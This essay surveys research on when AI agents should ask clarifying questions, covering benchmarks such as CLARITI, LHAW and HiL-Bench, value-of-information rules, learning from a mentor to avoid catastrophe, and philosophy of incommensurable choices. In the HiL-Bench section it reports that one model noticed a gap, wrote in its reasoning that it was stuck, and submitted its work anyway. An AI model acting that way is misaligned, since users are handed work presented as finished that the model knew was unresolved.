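People who report software bugs often leave out details, and they may not be able to answer all of a programmer's questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing details matter and which ones users can supply. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 real bug reports, leaving some kinds of information out of each. On a sample of 700 rewrites, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

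They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over the combinations it appears in. Error information, such as the message the program printed when it crashed, scored highest at 0.183, followed by details of how to implement the fix at 0.098 and a description of what the program should have done at 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so this order is only suggestive. Error messages probably help because they often point to the file where the problem is.

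Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable by the user if the answer was in the original report but missing from the rewrite. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as "Which Python version?" Unanswerable ones were about the program's internals or required a programmer's judgment, such as "What is the optimal version?" This test is rough because users may know things they didn't put in the report.

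The researchers used both findings as rewards to train a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions before the coding agent started work. On 250 reports, the results were:

| Who asked the questions | Reports resolved | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 resolved about the same number of reports, differing by only three, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. About 26% of its questions were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Only 37% of each model's questions were answerable. When the researchers removed the reward for answerability, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They think unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material.

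### Who asks too much and who asks too little

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer tasks, which take dozens or hundreds of steps and where an interruption is more of a nuisance. The researchers started with complete tasks from three existing tests. A language model found the important details, such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer, and removed one or two of them. The researchers then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing details mattered. They kept 285 variants, including some where agents could work out what was missing. A simulated user answers questions about the removed details and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgment.

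The five models date from late 2025. The first three columns below give the share of attempts in which the agent asked anything. The last two cover only those attempts, and give the share in which a language-model judge found that the agent had asked too much or too little.

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Coding | Asked too much | Asked too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% | 21% |
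| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 8% | 31% |

The last column probably understates the problem because it excludes every attempt in which the agent asked nothing, including all of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts at the coding tasks. But not asking wasn't always a mistake, since agents could reliably infer the missing detail in 35 of the 100 coding variants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked about coding and solved 79% of these variants whether or not it had a user to ask.

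Asking helped most on the tool-use tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the original tasks in at least one of three attempts. When details were missing, it solved 47%, which rose to 78% when it could ask a user about them. GPT-5.2 improved about as much but asked more questions, so it gained less per question.

Agents seem to notice missing information more easily than vague information. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase like "the file", agents often assumed they knew which file it was. They were sometimes more likely to notice the gap and ask when the researchers deleted the detail completely. Ordinary instructions are full of such vague phrases, so agents may often fail to ask about them.

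The prompt also affected how many questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked. It asked 266 in 300 attempts when the prompt said that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when the prompt said that the user was very busy. With the busy user, it completed less of the work, but each question helped more.

### HiL-Bench and the models of late 2026

In the LHAW tests, the instruction itself lacks a detail. Often an agent can't tell that anything is missing until it starts work. For example, a request to count a racing team's quick pit stops may sound clear until the agent opens the database and finds pit-stop times but no definition of "quick".

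In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks with unclear instructions, half about databases and half about software. The tasks contain 1,131 gaps, which are missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. To pass a task, the agent has to resolve every gap in it, and it can ask a simulated person who answers only questions about the gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11% when it could see only the instructions.

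In April 2026, the best models did badly. The table shows how many tasks they solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when they had to ask for it.

| Model | Databases, full information | Databases, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
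| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The GPT models mostly didn't notice gaps in the instructions and carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed a gap, wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, and submitted its work anyway. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59% of the gaps, but only 36% of its questions were about a real gap. Trinh and colleagues think models are worse at asking about software because they know so much about it, and fall back on common practice when the user wanted something else.

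Newer models do much better. On December 5, 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 79.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3% and Grok 4.7 scored 76.0%, but the margins of error are over 4 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 62.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 59.0%. GPT-5.4 was still near the bottom with 9.7%. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the April results, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but averaged about 24% in April. Even allowing for that difference, the best scores rose substantially in eight months.

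These agents can't have reached such scores by guessing, because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. But the ranking gives the share of tasks solved, not the share of questions that were worth asking, so an agent could score well by asking about everything, which would annoy users. Asking also still seems harder for these models than coding. In October, Scale Labs listed Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2% on a newer version of the coding test from which HiL-Bench takes its software tasks. This comparison is rough because the tasks and set-ups differ.

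Training probably explains some of the progress, though the companies' methods aren't public. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32B open model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap in the instructions, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking about software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the models learned something general about when to ask.

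### Open-ended questions to real people

All of these tests use simulated users. The best evidence from real people is older. For *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 388 people, having published their analysis plan in advance. They call their approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 spent up to five minutes asking participants about one of three things: which news articles they like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what makes an email address valid. Some answered open-ended questions such as "What hobbies or activities do you enjoy?", while others answered yes-or-no questions or judged examples. For comparison, other participants wrote a description of their preferences without help or, for news articles only, labeled existing examples.

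Participants then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgments from what they had told it. Open-ended questions led to better predictions than the older methods for news articles and email addresses, and did about as well for stealing bread. People generally found answering the model's questions less mentally demanding than writing a description, and they said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

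Questions that raise new considerations could be a worry, because they might also change people's minds. Li and colleagues compared people who had talked to the model with people who had only written a description, and found that similar shares of each group said yes to each case. They concluded that the conversations didn't shift people's preferences. But the shares would also match if the conversations had pushed as many people towards yes as towards no.

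### Tests with a hidden answer

All of these tests except GATE have an answer that is hidden from the agent. Matsnev removes words from a complete request and puts them back when the agent asks. CIGAsk's simulated user has a note of what the user really meant, and CLARITI's has the full bug report. Trinh and colleagues keep only gaps that have one unambiguous resolution. Pu and colleagues say that LHAW covers missing information, not requests with several valid interpretations. A good score shows that an agent can recover something already settled, which is useful, but these tests don't measure how it handles a goal whose meaning isn't settled.

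GATE scores predictions against people's own judgments, not a hidden instruction. But it treats each judgment as the person's preference and can't show when the person formed that preference. Someone who had never thought about whether stealing bread is wrong may have decided while talking to GPT-4, or only when they saw the test case.

The donor's question about shrimp couldn't be a HiL-Bench task, because it has no correct answer to store. If an agent asked it anyway, the simulated person would reply "irrelevant question", and in training the agent would lose 0.1 points. CIGAsk couldn't score the question either, because its reward also depends on a correct answer. Agents trained in these ways learn to ask when someone else already has the answer, but they may also learn not to ask people questions that nobody has settled.

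## How much does asking cost, and when should it stop?

So far, a question to the donor has cost 1 point, a number chosen for convenience. A real query cost includes the time the principal spends reading and thinking about the question. The principal may also lose track of what they were doing, and the agent may have to wait. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) point out that keeping someone on call is expensive in itself, and that people can't keep up with a machine that acts much faster than they do.

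Not asking can waste effort too, because the agent may have to redo work it did on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

### Ask while the answer is worth more than the question

Decision theory gives a simple stopping rule. The agent finds the question with the highest value of information and asks it if that value exceeds the query cost $c$. Otherwise it stops asking and acts. So the assistant should ask the donor when the odds are even, but not when it is already 95% sure of the broad sense. Once the donor has answered truthfully, asking again has no value.

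This rule accounts for the stakes, unlike a confidence threshold. Suppose a question would raise an agent's chance of being right from 60% to 70%. The question is worth 0.1 points if a right answer is worth 1 point, and 1 point if a right answer is worth 10. If asking deducts 0.5 points, the agent should ask only in the second case, even though it is equally unsure in both.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the rule to language models. The model estimates how likely each possible user intention is and drafts a few multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. It then simulates the replies to estimate what each question is worth. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping online. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one condition, the agent earned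 1 point for the right animal and 10 for the right diagnosis, and it scored 14.14 with the rule and 11.49 with the best confidence threshold.

Someone still has to decide how much a question burdens the person and how much each outcome is worth, even in the method that Dong and colleagues describe as free of parameters. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built a robot that asks a person to choose between two actions whenever the value of information exceeds a threshold $c$. They chose the $c$ that produced the number of questions they wanted. This is reasonable if the designer knows how many questions people will put up with, but it doesn't measure how much a question burdens them.

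### Paying to see the reward

A reinforcement-learning agent normally sees a reward after each action and learns which actions earn more reward. In active reinforcement learning, it sees the reward only if it makes a query, at a cost of $c$. It tries to maximize total reward, including the rewards it doesn't see, minus total query cost. One of Krueger and colleagues' examples is a clinical trial, where the reward is how well the patient does and measuring it takes an expensive test.

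In the simplest version, the agent chooses between a few treatments in each of a known number of rounds. Krueger and colleagues show that it should look for a while and then stop for good. If looking isn't worthwhile now, it will be even less worthwhile next round, because the agent will know nothing more and have fewer rounds left to use the information. This assumes that nothing new turns up between rounds. But agents on long tasks often discover gaps in their instructions halfway through, so they may have good reason to start asking again.

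Calculating exactly when to stop is much harder. With six treatments and 10,000 rounds, the calculation would have to consider roughly $10^{48}$ situations. A simpler rule, stopping when one more look isn't worth its cost, stops too early. Suppose treatment A has worked for 14 of 20 patients and treatment B for 12 of 20. If B works for the next patient, its success rate rises from 60% to 62%, still below A's 70%. No single result can change the agent's choice, so one more look has zero value under this rule, even though fifty more looks might show that B is better.

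Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that looks further ahead. The agent estimates how many looks, $m$, it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best one. It pays only if

$$c\,m < \alpha \times \text{(expected loss from settling on the current favorite now)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the designer sets. In simulations, this never quite beat the best alternative at a given query cost, but it coped better with different costs.

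Some rewards are never worth asking about. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing what that position is worth can't change how anyone plays. Krueger and colleagues built a test in which the agent walks down a long corridor that forks at the end. Only the two end points are worth asking about, and the agents that estimated the value of information for each position did best on this test.

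The methods of Dong and colleagues and of Myers and colleagues both look only one question ahead, so they may also stop too early.

### When asking nothing is best on average

An assistant can often guess what someone wants from what most people want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, built a model of when it should ask instead. Suppose someone wants a vacation plan and has $n$ preferences, each for the expensive or the cheap version of some part of the trip. Users come in two groups. Big spenders start out preferring the expensive version every time, and thrifty users the cheap one. Each preference then flips with probability $p$, since thrifty people sometimes splurge and big spenders sometimes save. The assistant knows $p$ and the size of each group, but not which group this user belongs to. It asks about $k$ preferences and guesses the rest, getting $B$ of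 them wrong. The user's utility is

$$U = n - k - B$$

The assistant loses 1 point whenever it asks about a preference, but if it guesses, it loses 1 point only when the guess is wrong. So a question is worthwhile only if the answer helps the assistant guess the other preferences.

With three preferences and two groups of equal size, the average utilities are:

| Chance that each preference flips | No questions | One question | Two questions |
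|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.50 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 1.36 | 0.68 |

If the assistant asks nothing, it gets half of the preferences wrong on average. If preferences never flip, one answer reveals the user's group, and the assistant gets the other two preferences right. When 10% flip, the answer predicts each of the others with 82% accuracy, and one question is still worth asking. Once more than about 15% flip, the answer predicts the other preferences too poorly, and asking nothing is best.

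Asking also becomes less worthwhile when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose there are six preferences, none of them flip, and 90% of users are big spenders. If the assistant asks nothing and plans an expensive trip, big spenders get a utility of 6 and thrifty users get 0, for an average of 5.4. If it asks one question, everyone gets 5. An assistant that maximizes the average will therefore ask nothing, even though each thrifty user loses 5 points compared with asking and each big spender gains only 1.

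Thrifty users lose out because there are too few of them to justify asking everybody, even though a single answer would tell the assistant everything about them. When preferences never flip, one question raises the average only if the smaller group's share of users, multiplied by the number of preferences $n$, is more than 1. Here the product is 0.6, but with 30 preferences it would be 3, and the assistant should ask. Thrifty users could avoid the problem by mentioning their budget at the start, but the model treats the first request as fixed.

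A designer who cares about inequality can give more weight to users who do badly. Park and colleagues found that a moderate extra weight usually calls for more questions when preferences rarely flip, but a very large one calls for fewer. With 25 preferences, equal groups and a 10% chance of flipping, as the weight increased, the best number of questions rose from 4 to 6, then fell to 2. Under the most extreme weighting, only the worst-off user matters. However many questions the assistant asks, some possible user disagrees with all its remaining guesses and gets zero, so questions can't help that user.

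The researchers also tested the idea on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the rest as disliked, and set the query cost at 0.3 instead of 1. Average utility was highest with four questions. One or two questions did no better than none, so an assistant that judged each question by itself would have asked none. When the researchers gave a lot of weight to people who did badly, asking about all ten kinds was best.

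In the model, a question burdens every user equally. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the burden depends in practice on the person's circumstances and on the question. They also assume that the assistant knows exactly how common each kind of user is.

### Answers that arrive too late

On a long task, an answer may be less useful the later it arrives. To measure this, Gulati and colleagues took 84 LHAW tasks with missing information and supplied the information themselves at set points. They made more than 6,000 runs with models from late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, for tool-use tasks only, DeepSeek V3.2.

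The agents received the missing information in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format," and couldn't ask anything themselves. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the model usually took with full instructions. For comparison, the researchers also ran each task with full instructions from the start, and again without ever supplying the missing information.

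The table shows the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent hasn't been told exactly what to produce, and a missing input means it hasn't been told which data to use or where to find it.

| Tasks and missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
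| Tool use, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Office work, goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Office work, input | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Coding, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Coding, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On tool-use tasks, a goal supplied at 10% was almost as good as full instructions, but by 70% it was useless. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, but without further information the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When they learned at 50% that the user wanted CSV, two of the three had to throw away several steps of work. By 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

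Agents can sometimes find a missing input themselves. When a task mentioned "the customer database" without saying which table to use, agents listed the tables and eventually found the right one. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying a goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, while clarifying an input keeps its value until about halfway.

The contrast is less clear in the results. On tool-use tasks, an input supplied at 30% or 50% raised success by only 0.03, less than a goal supplied at the same points. The steep fall for goals appears only on these tasks. The office tasks were so hard that even agents with full instructions rarely succeeded, so timing could make little difference. In coding, a goal supplied at 90% still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. That may be partly because some coding runs were only one step long, so all five messages arrived at the same moment.

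Gulati and colleagues also say that deferring any kind of clarification past the midpoint of a task is worse than never asking. Their results fit this for inputs clarified 90% of the way through tool-use tasks, but in coding tasks, clarifying goals or inputs late was always better than not clarifying them. The groups were small, with 18 combinations of task and model for tool-use goals and 28 for inputs, so some of the differences are probably noise.

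Late answers also wasted work, because agents had already taken steps that an agent with full instructions wouldn't have. On office tasks, these made up 0% of the steps taken before the answer when it came at the 10% point, and 21.7% when it came at the 90% point. On tool-use tasks, the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures overstate the waste because they include useful exploration.

In a separate test, the researchers let three models decide whether and when to ask questions, in 100 office sessions each. They warned the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues consider these questions too late to clarify a goal, but on office tasks, supplying the goal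 10% of the way through hadn't helped either. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude.

They advise checking the goal within the first few steps and asking about inputs before the halfway point. But agents often need to explore before they know what to ask, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in HiL-Bench. A sensible compromise may be to read first, then ask before starting to build.

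### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent can redo a file it saved in the wrong format, but it may not be able to get a donation back. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can't safely learn by trial and error. At each step, the agent either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Even a 99.9% chance at each step leaves only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

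To learn anything from past answers, the agent needs similar situations to call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization:

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $\mu$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in situation $x$. It depends on whether the agent does what the mentor would do there, $\pi^m(x)$, or copies what the mentor did in another situation $x'$, $\pi^m(x')$. The extra risk from copying is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

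Even with this assumption, they prove that if the agent's rate of asking falls towards zero as the task gets longer, its chance of catastrophe approaches certainty in the worst case, even if the mentor would always have avoided catastrophe. To stay safe in every case, the agent would have to keep asking at a steady rate forever.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find the right action in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess between two actions on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. Each mistake has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of causing catastrophe, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe through all 450,000 mistakes is about 1 in 77,000.

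This worst case requires a mentor whose choices follow no learnable pattern. Plaut and colleagues also prove that the agent can do much better if it knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. "Simple enough" here means that the set has a finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has a finite VC dimension and the situations the agent faces aren't too concentrated in one place. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of choices the policies could produce. Under these conditions, as the task gets longer, the agent's rate of asking falls towards zero and its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

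Their algorithm follows policies that fit the mentor's past answers and occasionally asks at random to check them. It also asks before taking an action if the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. The random checks keep mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being too dangerous. Unlike the earlier stopping rule, this doesn't require the agent to estimate what an answer is worth, which would be hard in an unfamiliar situation.

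An agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore consider agents that also have to earn a high reward. They describe a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without help. Some earlier theories would count an agent in Hell as a success, because nothing it does afterwards matters. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's whole run with the run the mentor would have had from the same starting point. Under similar conditions, they prove that the average shortfall per step and the rate of asking both fall towards zero.

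The rate of asking may fall very slowly, however. If it takes $d$ numbers to describe a situation, the limit they prove on the number of questions in $T$ steps grows as

$$T^{(2d+1)/(2d+2)}$$

Leaving out constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when one number is enough, and about 530,000 when ten are needed. Plaut and colleagues suggest that the agent would need to ask far fewer questions if it started with a set of examples instead of learning everything from the mentor.

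They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure perfectly how far each new situation is from earlier ones, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem. Language-model agents often miss much simpler gaps, such as a vague reference to "the file". The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor, who must have a fixed policy that covers every situation. Shrimp may be as unfamiliar to the donor as to the assistant, and then the donor has no policy on them for the assistant to learn.

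## Can an agent tell a missing fact from a question with no settled answer?

An assistant that asks about shrimp should know whether it needs a fact or a decision. If a fact is missing, it should ask somebody who knows the fact or could find it out. If nothing settles the question, it needs a decision from somebody with the authority to make it. An assistant that mistakes an open question for a missing fact may keep looking for evidence that doesn't exist, or assume that the donor's offhand reply reveals what they meant all along. The opposite mistake is just as bad. An assistant shouldn't ask the donor to decide whether a new perch prevents broken bones, because that is a question of fact.

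### The Identification Problem

Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't recognize one important kind of open question, the choice between incommensurable options, where neither is better and they aren't equally good. Wang calls this the Identification Problem. In Wang's main example, from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the student would still have been torn if he had known exactly how each choice would turn out.

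Agents with several objectives usually handle them in one of two ways, one of which is a weighted sum. A self-driving car's planner, for example, scores each possible path on criteria such as safety, comfort and progress, multiplies the scores by weights that engineers have set, and takes the path with the best total. Because every path gets a single number, the agent has a complete ranking, and no two paths can be incommensurable.

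The other way is to find the Pareto front, the set of options that no alternative improves on in one respect without being worse in another. Wang compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with one of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Both bundles are on the front for anyone who likes both fruits, so the front is the same for a shopper who values them equally and one who finds them incommensurable. The front can even include pairs in which one option is obviously better, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because each option provides something the other doesn't.

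The agent's own uncertainty isn't a reliable sign either. If it gives two actions a 50% chance each, it may lack information, or the actions may be equally good or incommensurable. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, points out that an image classifier can give two classes similarly high scores or give every class a low score, and that low scores throughout may mean the object fits no existing category. But a blurred photo could presumably produce low scores too. Matsnev's agents reported their uncertainty about the request separately from uncertainty about what to do next, but they could give the same uncertainty score to a request with a missing detail and one with no settled meaning.

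Language models can say that a choice is hard, but Wang argues that they are predicting text about the choice, not weighing the options themselves. Even if Wang is right, an assistant can flag a hard choice to the donor without finding it hard itself. Wang's practical objection is more serious. When someone books Lisbon instead of Barcelona, the training data look the same whether they preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or started with no preference and formed one by thinking it over. Wang doubts that asking people to label their choices would fix this, because telling incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty takes careful conceptual work.

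### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a test that separates incommensurable options from equal ones. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains it with Ruth Chang's example of apple pie and lemon sorbet. You have tasted both, and neither tastes better to you. Then someone adds whipped cream to the pie, and you like it more than plain pie. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, you would now prefer the pie with cream to the sorbet, so if you still have no preference, they weren't equal.

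An agent could run this test on someone's choices. Suppose a traveler picks Lisbon over Barcelona half the time, and still does when Lisbon is $10 cheaper, but always picks the cheaper trip when both go to Lisbon. The noisy-choice model that robots use can't fit this pattern. The first two results imply that both Lisbon trips have the same reward as Barcelona, so the traveler should choose between the two Lisbon trips at random. Wang says choices alone can't clearly separate incommensurability from equality or uncertainty, but given this pattern, that seems too pessimistic about equality.

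Wang is right about uncertainty, though. In *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability*, Flanigan and Halstead (2018) imagine comparing the lengths of two carrots when one is locked in a safe. Swapping the other carrot for one a millimeter longer wouldn't tell you which is longer, yet their lengths are comparable. In the donor's case, if the hen project improves from 10 to 11, it is still ahead on the narrow precisification and behind on the broad one, so the two projects aren't equal. But an assistant that had merely forgotten which sense the donor specified would also be unable to rank the projects after that improvement.

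Goodman asks whether the choice would still be hard if you knew everything relevant. In the dessert case, you have tried both and are the authority on what tastes good to you, so ignorance doesn't seem to be the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers, including John Broome, instead think that apparent incommensurability is really indeterminacy in the word "better". *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test can't rule out this explanation. An agent deciding whether to ask doesn't need to settle that dispute, because someone has to decide either way.

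### An ensemble that must be unanimous

Wang suggests giving an agent several reward functions with slightly different weights. If one option scores highest on all of them, the agent prefers it, and if the options score equally on all of them, it is indifferent. If the functions rank the options differently, the agent marks the choice as hard. What it should do next is a separate problem. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one, and who compare the permissible rankings to the members of a jury.

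Suppose Lisbon scores 6 for cost and 2 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 2 and 6. One reward function puts 60% of the weight on cost and the other puts 40%. A discount raises Lisbon's cost score to 7, and a large discount raises it to 9.

| Trip | 60% weight on cost | 40% weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Lisbon | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Lisbon with a discount | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Lisbon with a large discount | 6.2 | 4.8 |

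Some of the reward functions rank Lisbon higher and others rank Barcelona higher, and the small discount doesn't change that. With the large discount, they all give the same ranking. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test, which no single weighted sum can pass.

However, the result depends on the range of weights. If the designer had used 45% and 55% instead, the small discount would have made Lisbon the unanimous choice. The ensemble shows which choices are hard given a particular view of which trade-offs are permissible, and someone has to supply that view.

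A natural way to find questions with no settled answer is to train several models on different samples of people's choices and see where they disagree. But models also disagree where they have too little data. The robot that learned to carry coffee had many candidate reward functions that disagreed about the laptop because the robot lacked information. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimization, a family of methods for acting well when the correct weights are unknown, by saying that the ensemble is based on the assumption that there are no correct weights. This difference is in what the designer assumes, so two agents could have identical reward functions and disagree internally about the same cases, although one lacks data and the other faces an open question.

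More data would help distinguish a missing fact from a question with no settled answer. If the models disagree less as they see more examples, the disagreement was probably due to a lack of data. If it persists, indeterminacy becomes more likely, but the new examples may also be irrelevant, as a million choices about dogs and hens might be to a question about shrimp. Agreement isn't conclusive either. If developers settle every split between labelers by majority vote, all the models may learn the same boundary, even in cases where the labelers would have accepted either answer. Wang doesn't test whether the ensemble is technically feasible. A useful trial would need to include both gaps that data could fill and gaps that it couldn't.

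### Would any further fact settle the case?

The most direct sign of an open question is that no further fact would settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she calculates his body mass index and, if she is still in doubt, consults a weight-for-height chart. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method could settle whether he is obese. Most unclear cases are borderline only relative to a particular method, and another method could settle them.

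An agent can't try every possible method, so it may decide too early that a question has no answer. Detectives sometimes couldn't tell which identical twin had committed a murder until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. A snake's tail begins where the rib cage ends, even though "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds like a question with no answer.

The assistant could ask the donor, "Is there anything I could find out about shrimp that would settle this for you?" If the donor names something, such as whether shrimp guard an injured limb, the assistant has a fact to look up. If the donor says that none of the findings the assistant can suggest would settle the question, it is probably open, though both may have overlooked something.

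### Do people disagree or change their answers?

People disagree about borderline cases, such as whether an elevator is a vehicle, but also about plain facts. In *The Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) gave London students the statement that Adidas produces more shoes than Reebok. Fewer than 90% agreed on either answer, although production figures would settle the question. People may also disagree because they have different standards in mind, as when a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old disagree about who is old. The assistant might therefore learn little about what this donor meant from a survey about the word "suffering".

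Another possible sign is that one person gives different answers on different days. Hampton and colleagues had 32 students judge 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half could answer only "true" or "false". The others were told to answer "true" or "false" only if they were 100% sure, and otherwise to say they weren't. The table shows how often answers stayed the same, adjusted for the extra option.

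| Type of statement | True or false only | With "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 82% | 90% |
| Categories, such as "an olive is a fruit" | 82% | 81% |
| The student's own life | 88% | 86% |

When students had to answer true or false, they changed their answers about facts and about categories equally often, so a changed answer doesn't show which kind of question it was. The "not sure" answers were a better clue, because students repeated 80% of them on general knowledge questions but only about half on the other two types. Someone who doesn't know which company makes more shoes still doesn't know a week later, whereas someone unsure how to categorize olives may feel sure next time. In later experiments, a "not sure" option also did not make people more consistent about their moral beliefs, aspirations and likes.

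An agent probably can't tell a missing fact from an open question by checking whether a person's "I don't know" stays steady or changes when the question is repeated. The statements about students' own lives have true answers, yet they followed the same pattern as categories. Hampton and colleagues suggest that people can always find something in memory that bears on such questions and that they weigh it differently each time, so an unsteady answer may show only that someone is weighing considerations. These results are also averages over many statements, so repeating one question to one donor would show very little and double the number of queries.

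The students were no more consistent about what was definitely a fruit than about what was a fruit, which suggests that the edge of the unclear region is unclear too. But in the ensemble, that region has a sharp edge. In the example with weights of 40% and 60%, the choice stops being hard as soon as Lisbon's cost score passes 8.

### Do people accept either verdict?

Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, proposes that a case is borderline when two people can give conflicting verdicts without either being at fault. If they disagree about a definite case, at least one of them must have made a cognitive mistake.

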